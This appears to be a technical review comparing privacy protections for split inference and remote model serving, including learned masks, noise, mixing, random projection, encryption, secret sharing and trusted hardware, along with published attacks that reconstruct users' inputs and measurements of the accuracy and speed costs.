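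The transform learns to keep the model's predictions close to the original while making the embeddings less informative. Roberts and colleagues, who all work for Protopia, compared several privacy terms on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using two attackers. The first picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the transformed one. The second ranks tokens by that distance, learns which rank the true token usually has, and always picks the token at that rank.

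| Privacy term in training | Change in average benchmark score | Success of nearest-token attack | Success of usual-place attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | −5.49 points | 0.02% | 96.8% |
| Absolute cosine similarity | −0.01 points | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Mutual information | −0.72 points | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Mutual information and absolute cosine similarity | −2.44 points | 18.8% | 18.8% |

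The nearest-token test is badly misleading for the first row. Training pushed each embedding as far as possible from the original, so the nearest token was almost never right, but the farthest one usually was. The version in the second row leaks an enormous amount of information by the paper's own estimate, even though its results in the table look ideal. A likely reason is that it adds almost no noise, in which case someone with a copy of the transform could learn to reverse it.

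Roberts and colleagues therefore combine mutual information with absolute cosine similarity, and add a third term that keeps the embeddings at a normal length. They also use their estimate of mutual information to calculate an upper bound on an attacker's success. For the version trained on mutual information alone, the bound is 16.4%, but the nearest-token attack identified 65.6% of tokens. The bound applies to single numbers within an embedding and evidently does not limit the recovery of whole tokens.

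Neither attack in the table trains a network on transformed prompts, though an attacker with a copy of the transform could easily do so. Roopa and Roopa broke a different mask that also adds a learned change to each embedding. Their attack may not carry over to a transform that adds fresh noise, but their result is a good reason to test this one independently. For large models, training also takes up to two days on as many as 512 A100 processors.

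### Changes that cancel out

Some methods transform the numbers in a way that the user or a trusted machine can undo exactly. Covariant obfuscation changes the data and the model's weights together, so the changes cancel. In the STIP protocol, a simple example, the user secretly reorders the numbers in each embedding and the model's owner reorders the rows of the weights to match, so the layer's result stays the same. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) points out that this fails for a model with public weights, because the server can work out the secret order by comparing the reordered weights with the originals.

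GELO leaves the weights alone and mixes the hidden states of different tokens. Suppose a batch contains two hidden states, h₁ and h₂. A trusted processor sends h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ to an ordinary one, which multiplies both by the public weights W and returns the results. Adding the two results and halving gives h₁W, and subtracting and halving gives h₂W. In general, for a table H of hidden states and a secret mixing table A,

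$$A^{-1}\big((AH)W\big)=HW$$

The trusted processor draws a new A for every batch, so an attacker cannot combine observations from several batches to find it.

Unlike a mask on a phone, GELO requires the prompt to first reach a trusted processor in the data centre, which runs the first few layers, the last layer and everything else except certain large multiplications. It also needs batches with many tokens. With only one hidden state, A is a single number, which scales the hidden state but leaves its pattern intact. When a model generates text one token at a time, the batch therefore has to combine requests from many users.

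With GELO, Llama-2-7B chose the same next token as the ordinary model every time at 32-bit precision and at least 98.8% of the time at 16-bit precision. In a test of the multiplications alone, GELO took 20 to 33% longer for most batch sizes. A working prototype on separate processors ran at 669 tokens per second, compared with 3,679 without GELO. Belikov and Fedotov attribute this to slow data transfer, which they regard as an engineering problem, but they have not yet shown that a finished system would be fast.

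Mixing alone did not protect every hidden state, since a standard method for separating mixed signals recovered some almost perfectly from lightly protected batches. Belikov and Fedotov therefore add random rows, equal to about 5% of the batch and up to ten times as large as real hidden states. With the largest rows, even the better reconstructions had a cosine similarity to the originals below 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match.

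Belikov and Fedotov also trained a network to detect which texts were in a batch, an easier task than reconstructing them. With weak random rows, it assigned 82% of its probability to the right texts, compared with 6% by chance. Stronger rows brought that figure close to chance. A network with 60 million parameters also failed to unmix strongly protected batches. Belikov, who works for the SingularityNET Foundation, and Fedotov, who works for Singularity Compute, were testing their own system, GELO, so a determined outside attacker might do better.

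### An attack from outside

In August 2026, Huang, Hong and Wei of Ant Group ran a broader test, attacking nine published defences (*DeepInvert*, 2026). They recommend more research on cryptographic alternatives, and all three helped develop one, BumbleBee.

Their most striking result concerns ObfusLM, a defence from 2025. The user secretly shuffles the vocabulary to hide from the server which token each entry stands for, and blends the embeddings of similar tokens. An attacker can build copies of the defence with their own random shuffles and train a decoder on them. An earlier attack, InvBert, worked this way, but its decoder overfitted to the copy and often failed on the real system.

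DeepInvert also learns from the real messages, although the attacker does not know their contents. The program hides part of a message and trains the decoder to make the same predictions as when it sees more of the message. This forces the decoder to rely on context, which remains useful regardless of the shuffle. Training alternates between the real messages and labelled examples from seven copies of the defence.

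On film reviews, with a RoBERTa model judging whether each was positive, DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of tokens from ObfusLM, compared with 26.2% for InvBert. That figure depends on how many real messages the attacker has:

| Real messages used in training | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| 50 other messages | 40.2% |
| 1,821 other messages | 54.5% |
| Those 1,821 and the messages under attack | 73.5% |

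The last row is realistic for a server that stores its traffic, since it has the target messages and can run the 7 to 10 hours of training on one processor. The 54.5% applies to messages that arrive after training. When the labelled examples came from Wikipedia instead of film reviews, recovery fell from 73.5% to 47.1%. ObfusLM lowered the model's own accuracy from 95.4% to 86.4%.

Generation was harder to protect. The next table shows results for medical questions answered by Llama-3-8B. ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Santext replaces words with similar ones, while DPNR and DP-Forward add random noise.

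| Defence | Answer quality (ROUGE-1) | Tokens recovered by InvBert | Tokens recovered by DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| DPNR | 0.725 | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Santext | 0.539 | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| ObfusLM | 0.471 | 45.7% | 80.4% |
| DP-Forward | 0.023 | 8.0% | 8.4% |

Only DP-Forward kept most of the prompt private, and it made the answers useless. With ObfusLM, answer quality fell by about 40% and the attacker still recovered four tokens in five. On Qwen3.5-27B, DeepInvert recovered 85.2% of tokens against the same defence. Medical terms, names and numbers were nearly as exposed as other words, and the attacker recovered 76.9% of them on Llama. In one example, the attacker recovered a patient's age, vomiting and antidepressant, but got the temperature and pulse wrong and changed major depression to minor depression.

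Huang and colleagues found a milder conflict when the server only has to classify a whole sentence. On the film reviews, DP-Forward and another noise-based defence, CAPE, could limit token recovery while preserving the model's accuracy. When the server had to label the names of people and places within a text, both defences reduced the model's score to zero at their recommended settings. Huang and colleagues did not test AloePri, a recent scheme based on covariant obfuscation, because it has no open-source implementation.

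## How does masking compare with noise, random projection and mixing?

A device can also obscure data without training a mask, by blurring part of a picture, adding random noise, multiplying the data by a secret matrix, or mixing several pictures together. These methods take little enough computation to run on a phone, but researchers have broken several of them, and some of the same weaknesses affect learned masks.

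### Blurring and redaction

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, pixelation gives each block of pixels a single colour, and redaction paints over an area. The server can usually run its ordinary model on the result, but the device has to know in advance what is sensitive and then find it. A device that detects only faces will leave a letter on a table uncovered. Covering everything that seems irrelevant can also ruin the task, as it did when the accuracy of Higgins and colleagues' lipstick detector fell to chance.

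Even a blur in the right place may leave enough information to identify someone. Pixelating a 64 by 64 pixel face in 8 by 8 blocks leaves 192 colour values, and telling a few hundred people apart takes very little information. Without undoing the blur, an attacker can blur their own photographs of the candidates in the same way and train a classifier on them. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) showed that such classifiers accurately recognise blurred and pixelated faces, objects and handwritten digits. *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) therefore tests identification separately from reconstruction.

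Stronger blurring is safer. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) argues that a wide enough blur effectively removes all facial detail, and notes that Google Street View had blurred faces and number plates since 2009 without a major incident. If the server does not need the area, filling it with a solid colour is safer still.

### Noise with a guarantee

Local differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a message, whatever they already know and however they analyse it. Let M be the random procedure that turns an input into a message. For any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible messages, the procedure must satisfy

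$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. At zero, the message reveals nothing.

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, is a simple example of local differential privacy. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then at most three times as likely from one person as from another, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the true answer is yes for 30% of 10,000 people, about 40% will say yes (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25). The analyst can estimate the true share as (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.30, typically to within about one percentage point. Google, Apple and Microsoft have used local differential privacy to collect such statistics, according to *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation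 Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Ha, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026).

The survey works because the errors in thousands of people's answers largely cancel out. Split inference can't rely on this averaging because the server has to answer a question about one picture, and a single randomised answer is wrong a quarter of the time.

With ten categories the conflict is worse. Suppose the server recognises every digit with probability p. By the definition, a picture of a 3 must also produce each of the nine wrong answers with probability at least p/e^ε. The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

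$$p\le\frac{1}{1+9e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 1, no server can exceed 23% accuracy. With ε = 5, the limit is 94%.

For numerical data, a device can use the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise with an average size of

$$b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here Δ is the largest possible sum of the absolute differences between two inputs' numbers. For one number between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the noise has an average magnitude of 1, as large as the whole range. Averaging over 10,000 people reduces the typical error to about 0.014. A trusted collector who published only the average would need noise of only about 0.0001, because one person can change that average by at most 0.0001.

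Protecting a whole picture requires far more noise. If a device sends 8,192 features between 0 and 1, Δ is 8,192, and even a loose privacy budget of 10 requires noise averaging 819 in magnitude on every feature. The same applies to a sentence, because replacing it can change every number in every token's embedding. Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number of features, but the guarantee then has a small probability of failing.

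Ha and colleagues reduce the damage by shifting noise from the feature directions that most affect the server's model to those that have little effect on it. They use public data to find the directions that matter most. The device stretches the features along those directions before adding noise, then shrinks the noisy features back. The guarantee still holds because the stretching depends only on public information.

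In their tests on CIFAR-10 pictures with severely altered brightness, this raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points for the Laplace mechanism and 20 for variants of another mechanism, PrivUnit. But the privacy budget was 7.5, so in the worst case, an attacker who has narrowed the input down to two equally likely pictures could pick the right one 99.9% of the time, which is odds of about 1,800 (e^7.5) to 1.

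Some researchers use a weaker privacy guarantee that covers only inputs close to each other. Hwang and colleagues point out that closeness often has no clear meaning, especially when it means distance between features. Calibrating the noise for a neural network also requires knowing the network's worst-case sensitivity, which is very hard to compute.

### Arden and noise on split features

*Not Just Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied differential privacy to split inference in a system called Arden. The device deletes some input values, either at random or because the user marked them as sensitive. It then runs a few frozen layers, limits the size of their outputs and adds Laplace noise. The server trains its part of the network on ordinary features, noisy features, and noisy features altered in the way that most increases the model's error.

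| What the server receives | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pictures | 98.2% | 93.2% | 87.4% |
| Features without protection | 97.4% | 91.2% | 83.2% |
| Protected features, ordinary server part | 50.2% | 40.9% | 32.7% |
| Protected features, server part trained on noise | 98.2% | 90.0% | 79.5% |
| Stated privacy budget ε | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

Training the server part on noise recovered most of the lost accuracy. The device also did little work. Processing 100 pictures took 3.3 seconds and 1.29 joules on a phone, including sending the data and waiting for replies, compared with 12.2 seconds and 8.37 joules for running the largest of the tested classifiers entirely on the phone.

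Arden's guarantee applies only to inputs that differ in one item, such as a pixel, so two different digits may still be easy to tell apart. This is why the digit result can exceed the 18% accuracy limit that the formula above gives for a budget of 0.7.

Even the one-item guarantee seems overstated. Wang and colleagues scale the noise to the largest change in any single feature, but the Laplace mechanism requires the total change across all features, and one pixel can affect many of them. The stated budget therefore holds for each feature separately, but the server receives them all. Random deletion adds little protection. If the noise alone gives a budget of 1, deleting 10% of the inputs lowers it only to ln(0.9e + 0.1), or about 0.93.

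Arden may still hide a lot in practice, because a network trained to remove the noise could hardly reconstruct the digits at the chosen setting. But this evidence comes from an attack, as does the evidence for learned masks.

In *A Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning Approach for Face Recognition with Edge Computing*, Mao, Yi and colleagues also set the privacy budget for individual positions in the features rather than for a whole picture. They trained a face recogniser with only the first convolution layer on the phone. They recommend budgets of 2 to 5 and report that privacy was "almost gone" at 14 to 20. Fan and colleagues found that shallower split points need more noise for the same protection. Learned noise, as in Shredder, can reduce the accuracy loss but lacks the kind of guarantee that a privacy budget provides.

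### Secret random projection

Random projection multiplies the data by a secret table of random numbers. A small example uses a table that rotates points:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

A rotation can turn (5, 0) into (3, 4) and (5, 5) into (−1, 7). The new numbers look unrelated to the originals, but the two points are still 5 apart. Rotations preserve distances exactly, while multiplying by a suitably scaled matrix of independent random numbers preserves them on average. Similar inputs therefore stay similar, which lets a server learn from projected data. This similarity also leaks information, because the server can tell when a user sends nearly the same picture twice.

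An attacker who knows that (5, 0) became (3, 4) can divide by 5 to find the first column of R. A second pair, (0, 5) and (−4, 3), gives the other column, and the attacker can then recover the input from every message made with R. In general, an attacker needs as many independent pairs as the input has numbers, which is 784 for a small picture of a digit.

Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, showed that an attacker can succeed with fewer known records. Their attacker knows some original records but not which outputs belong to them. Because the perturbation preserves distances, the attacker can match known records to outputs by comparing the distances within each group. On real data with 16 numbers per record, four known records were enough to estimate another record to within 7%, with a probability above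 0.8.

A projection matrix with fewer rows than columns protects better because it shrinks the data. Many inputs then give the same output, so even an attacker who has the matrix cannot simply reverse it. *On Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning for Internet of Things* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) measures this protection with a formula for the error of one simple estimate of the input. An attacker who knows what typical inputs look like could make a more accurate estimate.

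Their system gives each device its own table, so that one colluding device does not expose the others. The server has to train a new model on labelled, projected data from all the devices, and this model must in effect handle every table at once. The system worked for handwritten digits and spam detection with hundreds of devices and little loss of accuracy. They recommend it for data with simple or moderately complex patterns, which excludes most photographs. An alternative in which devices help train the model required 350 times as much computation as their system on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

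### Mixing pictures

Mixing hides one picture among others. Suppose a device has pictures a and b and sends the server 0.7a + 0.3b and 0.4a + 0.6b. If the server's layers, f, were linear, the device could unmix the replies, as GELO does, by doubling the first and subtracting the second to get f(a).

Real networks are not linear, so the server needs a model trained to handle mixtures. *DataMix* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that this approach leaves less than 20% of the computation on the device, with negligible loss of accuracy. It argues that nobody can undo the mixing without the device's private coefficients. But in the example above, the server can also recover *a* by doubling the first message and subtracting the second. It has to guess only a few coefficients, and it can recognise a correct guess because the result looks like a photograph.

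Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, demonstrated other weaknesses of plain mixing. If pixel values average zero, multiplying two unrelated pictures pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives a number near zero. The number is clearly larger for two mixtures that share a picture, so an attacker can find all the mixtures that contain the same picture and average them. If the other pictures in the mixtures come from a public collection, the attacker can also test each public picture separately. For three pictures from a collection of 10 million, that takes 10 million comparisons instead of more than 10²⁰ combinations. Huang and colleagues warned that FaceMix, which mixes features during inference, may be vulnerable in the same way.

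InstaHide was meant to prevent these attacks by also flipping the signs of randomly chosen pixels:

$$\tilde x=\sigma\circ(\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\dots+\lambda_kx_k)$$

The λs are the mixing proportions, and σ multiplies each pixel by 1 or −1 at random. The device chooses new proportions, signs and pictures to mix in every time. The method was designed mainly for training, but it also works for inference. The device then sends about ten encodings of each picture, and the server's predictions are averaged. With four pictures per mixture, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.3% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a version that mixed only training pictures reached 72.6%, compared with 77.4% without InstaHide.

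Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, broke InstaHide within months. They removed the effect of the sign flips by taking the absolute value of every pixel. They then trained a network to recognise when two encodings contained the same private picture, and used it to sort the encodings into groups. Each group shares one private picture while the other ingredients vary, so a program can solve for that picture. Mixing in more pictures made the attack stronger. It recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private pictures from the 5,000 encodings that InstaHide's designers had published as a challenge.

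During inference, the server would not need to sort the encodings by picture, because all the encodings of one picture arrive together. But it would have only about ten per picture, compared with 50 in the challenge. An attacker who has the public pictures could usually reconstruct a private picture from a single encoding.

*A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (2021) presented a second attack, partly because the first could produce pictures with the wrong colours. Pleșa, Clérot and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the idea in *Augmented Mixup Procedure for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Training*. They alter each picture slightly before mixing, to make the equations much harder to solve. They report that accuracy was similar to or better than InstaHide's and that attacks reconstructed the pictures much less accurately, but they chose and ran those attacks themselves.

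### NeuraCrypt's secret random network

*NeuraCrypt* (2021) is closer to neural network masking. A hospital passes each X-ray through a network with secret random weights and publishes the encodings for others to train on. The network encodes the X-ray one patch at a time, adds a mark for each patch's position and shuffles the patches. On two collections of chest X-rays, models trained on the encodings were about as accurate as models trained on the original images. The designers acknowledged that their tests could not prove privacy, and publicly challenged others to attack the scheme.

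In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved the first part, in which the attacker has all the original X-rays and all the encodings but does not know which encoding belongs to which X-ray. They made many random networks of the same design and trained a classifier to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given original. The classifier was right at most 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

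Combining the patches gave a weak match between whole pictures. The position marks then helped undo the shuffling, which improved the matches and so made the next round more accurate. The attack correctly matched all 14,643 X-rays in under six hours on one computer.

The matches also expose the secret network. Each pair of an original and its encoding provides about half a million known outputs, so 60 pairs provide more equations than the network's approximately 30 million weights.

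NeuraCrypt's designers replied that nobody who already had every original would need to attack the encodings. They regard the second part of the challenge, where the attacker has only the encodings and similar public X-rays, as the realistic one, and nobody had solved it. Carlini and colleagues agreed that their attack needs some known originals, but noted that anyone can get one by having a scan at the hospital. They also warned that published medical data must stay private for decades, while attacks keep improving.

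### What a useful encoding cannot hide

Carlini and colleagues (2020) also prove that this kind of encoding cannot be both useful and private in the strict cryptographic sense, which requires that an attacker who knows two candidate pictures be unable to tell which one the device encoded.

One of their arguments concerns encodings that support many tasks. Suppose models trained on the encodings can predict the answers to 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions about a picture, each with 75% accuracy. Two random pictures will differ on about 50 of those questions. To tell which of the two was encoded, an attacker can run the models for those 50 questions on the encoding and choose the picture that matches more of the predictions. If the errors are independent, the attacker will choose wrongly less than once in a thousand attempts.

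The 2021 paper extends this to encodings with a secret key, provided the attacker can request encodings of other pictures. Carlini and colleagues also consider a perfect encoding, which replaces each picture with a random one that has the same correct answer. They prove that anyone with access to such an encoder could learn the task from two labelled examples. The encoder must therefore already contain the knowledge the server was supposed to supply.

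These results do not rule out encodings that prevent reconstruction. Telling two known photographs apart is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. For this reason, Hwang and colleagues treat strong differential privacy as incompatible with useful encodings and try to limit reconstruction instead.

### Which lessons apply to learned masks

Learned masks are also vulnerable to attackers who can narrow down the possible inputs. A company that knows the client part of the network can test which of two photographs from a public profile a user sent, much as an attacker can check guesses at the words in a prompt. A mask can prevent this only by adding enough noise or by giving both photographs nearly the same features.

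Reusing a secret mask is dangerous for the same reason as reusing a secret table. By the rough count used for NeuraCrypt, about 240 matched pairs would give an attacker as many equations as PriMask's driver mask has weights, though the attacker might not be able to solve them. Successive video frames also resemble InstaHide's repeated encodings, because much of the scene stays the same while the noise changes.

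However, the proof about 100 questions does not apply to a mask trained for a single task, which can discard the answers to the other 99. NeuraCrypt could not do this because it had to preserve whatever a future model might need. It expanded a picture of 196,608 numbers into 524,288, while PriMask's driver mask passes its whole input through 120 numbers. An attacker also cannot undo such a learned mask by taking absolute values or solving linear equations. They have to train a decoder, which cannot recover details that the mask has removed.

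The table compares these methods with the two main kinds of learned mask. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Change on the server | Accuracy cost | Assurance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring or redaction | Usually none | Small if the task does not need the area | A solid cover removes the area completely | Misses what nobody thought to cover; classifiers can recognise blurred faces |
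| Local differential privacy | None required, but training on noise helps | Severe for whole pictures with a small budget | Proof against every attacker | Large budgets promise little |
| Arden | Retrained on noisy features | 0.1 to 7.9 points | Proof for individual features | The server receives all the features |
| Random projection | Trained on projected data | Small for simple data | Error formula for one simple attack | Known pairs reveal the table |
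| DataMix | Trained on mixtures | Negligible, according to its designers | Secrecy of a few coefficients | The server may be able to separate the mixtures |
| InstaHide | Trained on encodings | 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 | None since the 2020 attack | Repeated encodings reveal the picture |
| NeuraCrypt | Trained on encodings | Small on chest X-rays | No proof | Known originals reveal the secret network |
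| Learned first layers | Usually retrained | 1 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 | Tests against attacks; some bounds | Newly trained decoders |
| Secret extra network (PriMask, without adversarial training) | None | 1 to 5 points | Tests against attacks | Anyone who gets the mask can attack its user |

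## How does masking compare with encryption, several servers and trusted hardware?

A server can read the numbers in a masked message, but a message protected by encryption or a one-time random mask looks random to it. Other systems divide the data among several servers or send it to a chip designed to keep out even the server's operator.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers that it cannot read. In a toy version, the device has a secret key of 1,001 and hides each small number by adding a random multiple of the key. The server can then add a hidden 3 to a hidden 4:

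$$(3+7\times1001)+(4+2\times1001)=7+9\times1001$$

The server sees only 7,010, 2,006 and their sum, 9,016. The device divides the sum by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 7. Multiplication works too, since 7,010 × 2,006 leaves a remainder of 12. An attacker could work out this key from enough messages, so real schemes also add small random errors. These schemes are secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

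Masking was attractive partly because encryption was slow. In 2019, Xu and colleagues put the time to encrypt one 28-by-28-pixel image on a Raspberry Pi 2 at about ten minutes. Their own masks took a fraction of a millisecond for an image of that size, though on a faster board.

Devices can now encrypt much faster. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (Li, Zhang and Au, August 2026) combined encryption with split inference. A Raspberry Pi 4B ran the first two of VGG16's five convolution blocks on a 224 by 224 pixel picture, then took 17 seconds to encrypt the 401,408 features, more than 500 times as many numbers as the small image contains. The newer board is faster, and the encryption scheme, CKKS, packs up to 16,384 numbers into each encrypted block.

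The slow part is now the servers' work on the encrypted numbers. A nearby server ran one convolution layer, and a larger cloud server ran the rest.

| Step | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|
| Device runs the first two blocks | 0.7 |
| Device encrypts the features | 16.6 |
| Nearby server runs one layer | 214.5 |
| Cloud server runs the rest | 800.3 |
| Data transfer | 0.9 |
| Device decrypts the answer | 0.2 |

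The total is about 17 minutes per picture, averaged over 224 pictures that the system processed together in about 64 hours. For some 50 of those hours the cloud server was working on all the pictures at once, so nobody would get an answer after 17 minutes. Li and colleagues ran both servers on one machine with ordinary processors and calculated the transfer time from assumed connection speeds. Special hardware might be faster. The device has to upload about 95 megabytes per picture, and traffic between the servers brings the total to 276 megabytes.

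Encrypting the entire network would take even longer, an estimated 3.7 hours per picture. Running the first two blocks unencrypted on the device makes the system about 13 times as fast, and the server still cannot read the data it receives.

Accuracy falls because CKKS can only add and multiply. It cannot run ReLU, which has to check whether a number is negative. Li and colleagues replaced ReLU with (αz)² + z, where α is a learned constant, and this reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 88.5%. Encrypting the altered network did not change accuracy further.

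In return, the encryption hides both the picture and the answer, even if the two servers share everything they receive. But the device in this test hardly needed a server. *VeriSplit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports running all of VGG16 on a Raspberry Pi 4 in 1.7 seconds, about a tenth of the time that Li and colleagues' device spent on encryption alone. The encrypted version makes sense only if the company wants to keep its model secret. Li and colleagues assume it does, and allow at most 0.3% of the model's weights on the device.

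Combining homomorphic encryption with other cryptographic methods can be much faster than using it alone, at least for small networks. Zhang and colleagues cite 3.8 seconds for one such system, Delphi, on the ResNet-32 network, compared with a few hundred milliseconds for similar networks without protection.

### Masks that cancel exactly

A device can hide the input to a linear layer more cheaply by adding random numbers and later subtracting their effect. For an input x, weights W and a random mask r,

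$$(x+r)W-rW=xW$$

The device computes rW in advance and sends x + r. The server multiplies this by W and returns the result, and the device subtracts rW.

Such a mask can hide x perfectly if the numbers wrap around, as when a calculation keeps only the last digit. Suppose x is 3, W is 2 and r is 9. The device adds r to x to get 12 and sends the last digit, 2. The server multiplies it by W and returns 4. The device already has rW, which is 18, so it subtracts the last digit, 8, from 4. The result is −4, which wraps around to 6, the correct value of 3 × 2. The 2 reveals nothing about x to the server, because each x from 0 to 9 would produce it with exactly one r, and all ten values of r are equally likely.

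Like local differential privacy, this protection holds whatever the attacker already knows, but it avoids differential privacy's loss of accuracy because the device removes the mask afterwards. The device needs a fresh r every time. If it used the same r for two pictures, the server could subtract one message from the other and get the exact difference between the pictures.

A learned mask cannot offer this assurance. The server has to compute the answer from the masked data alone, so this data must depend on the picture in a way the server can use. The mask also uses the same weights for every picture, so an attacker can learn how it behaves.

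VeriSplit uses one-time masks to let a cheap smart-home device offload computation to a games console or PC in the same home. The masks cancel only in linear layers, so after each of these the device has to remove the mask, apply the activation function and add a new mask before sending the numbers out again. For vision transformers, VeriSplit sends out only the large fully connected layers and keeps everything else on the device.

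Zhang and colleagues tested this on a Raspberry Pi 4 limited to 1 GB of memory. A large vision transformer took 82 seconds to run locally, and 26 to 28 seconds with masks and checks on the PC's work. Much of that gain came from the shortage of memory, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that running the model locally would be significantly faster with 2 GB. The device also needed 13 to 14 seconds to prepare each mask, since computing rW takes as much work as running the layers. It can do this while idle, so the masks shorten the wait without reducing the device's total work.

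This method works poorly for convolutional networks because the device would have to exchange a huge amount of data with the PC at every layer. For VGG16, VeriSplit therefore sent the image unmasked and checked only that the PC had computed correctly. A slow internet connection would cause similar problems with other neural networks.

When a remote service keeps its model secret, someone must also compute rW. The device can't do it without the weights, and if the company does it, the company learns r and can remove the mask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the device's manufacturer could prepare the masks, but users would then have to trust the manufacturer.

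VeriSplit's masks are also weaker than the perfect version. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which do not wrap around, so a masked value near the end of the range reveals something. If x lies between 0 and 1 and r between −10 and 10, a message of 10.8 means that x is at least 0.8. An attacker who only has to decide whether x is 0 or 1 would get a conclusive message 5% of the time. (Zhang and colleagues' more cautious formula gives 9.5%.)

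In their simulation, an attacker who tried to recover single values did no better than random guessing with masks of this size. But an attacker who wants to know which of two photographs the device processed needs only one conclusive value, and would almost certainly find one among the thousands in a layer's input. Larger masks leak less, but rounding errors eventually make the output inaccurate. In the tests, accuracy held up until the masks were about 10,000 times as large as the range of the data.

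### Dividing the features among servers

VeriSplit can also hide the model's weights by splitting them between two PCs. If a weight is 6, one PC might get 5 and the other 1. For an input of 3 they return 15 and 3, which the device adds to get 18. Neither PC can work out the weight unless they cooperate.

Cryptographers call this secret sharing, and it can hide inputs too. *From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents PrivDFS, which borrows the idea but gives up the strict guarantee to run faster. The device runs a single convolution layer, then blurs the features, mixes their channels and adds noise. It cuts the result into patches, shifts them around and divides them among three servers. Each server runs a ResNet-18 on its share and returns a partial result, and a small network on the device combines the three.

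On CIFAR-10, the device needed about a seventieth of the computation it would need for an ordinary split deep enough to give similar privacy. The servers do more computation because each runs its own network.

Liu and colleagues attacked the shares with an image generator they had trained on similar pictures. The attacker could query the client part but did not know its weights. The face task was to recognise attributes such as smiling.

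| What the attacker sees | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | SSIM, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, faces | SSIM, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 96.8% | 0.952 | 91.3% | 0.840 |
| Features with Shredder's learned noise | 92.4% | 0.782 | 90.8% | 0.615 |
| A third of the channels, otherwise unchanged | 94.3% | 0.888 | 91.3% | 0.710 |
| One of three PrivDFS shares | 92.5% | 0.432 | 90.8% | 0.129 |
| Three of six PrivDFS shares | 92.4% | 0.436 | 90.7% | 0.134 |

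Liu and colleagues promise "no accuracy loss" in their abstract, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.3 points. Cutting and shifting the patches causes most of that loss and also provides most of the privacy. When they left out this step, accuracy returned to 96.4% and the SSIM rose to 0.909.

Each server's result on its own was right 8.5 to 10.8% of the time, about the same as guessing (10%). These figures may understate what a server can learn about the answer, because the server could train a better classifier on its share.

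Protection also weakened when the attacker had better data. An attacker with some pictures from CIFAR-10 itself reached an SSIM of 0.472, which adversarial training lowered to 0.268. Another version gives users different secret keys that change how the device mixes and divides the features. An attacker with unlimited pictures reached an SSIM of 0.77 after training on the right key and 0.19 without it. If that attacker saw only one share, as in the main test, the share must have contained most of the picture. A share in true secret sharing reveals nothing, however much data the attacker has. Supporting more keys also lowered accuracy, from 91.1% with two keys to 85.0% with 16.

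This assumes that the servers do not collude and that an attacker controls no more than half of them. Three servers rented from the same cloud company would offer little protection against that company, so the model's owner would need to find several independent companies and give each of them part of the model.

### Protected chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area inside a processor. The chip encrypts the memory of one program or virtual machine with keys that the server's operating system and administrators never receive. The model inside processes the readable picture or prompt, so it needs no changes and loses no accuracy.

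The device has to verify that it is talking to such a chip. In remote attestation, the chip measures the software that the server has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The device checks the signature and confirms that the measurement matches that of software it trusts. Only then does it send its data, encrypted for the protected area. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, points out that attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is correct, so someone still has to inspect the program for leaks.

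The slowdown from trusted hardware can now be very small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared language models with and without protection on the same machine, using Intel and Nvidia hardware. With protection, a 229-billion-parameter model ran about 1.5% slower on four graphics processors and about 3% slower on eight.

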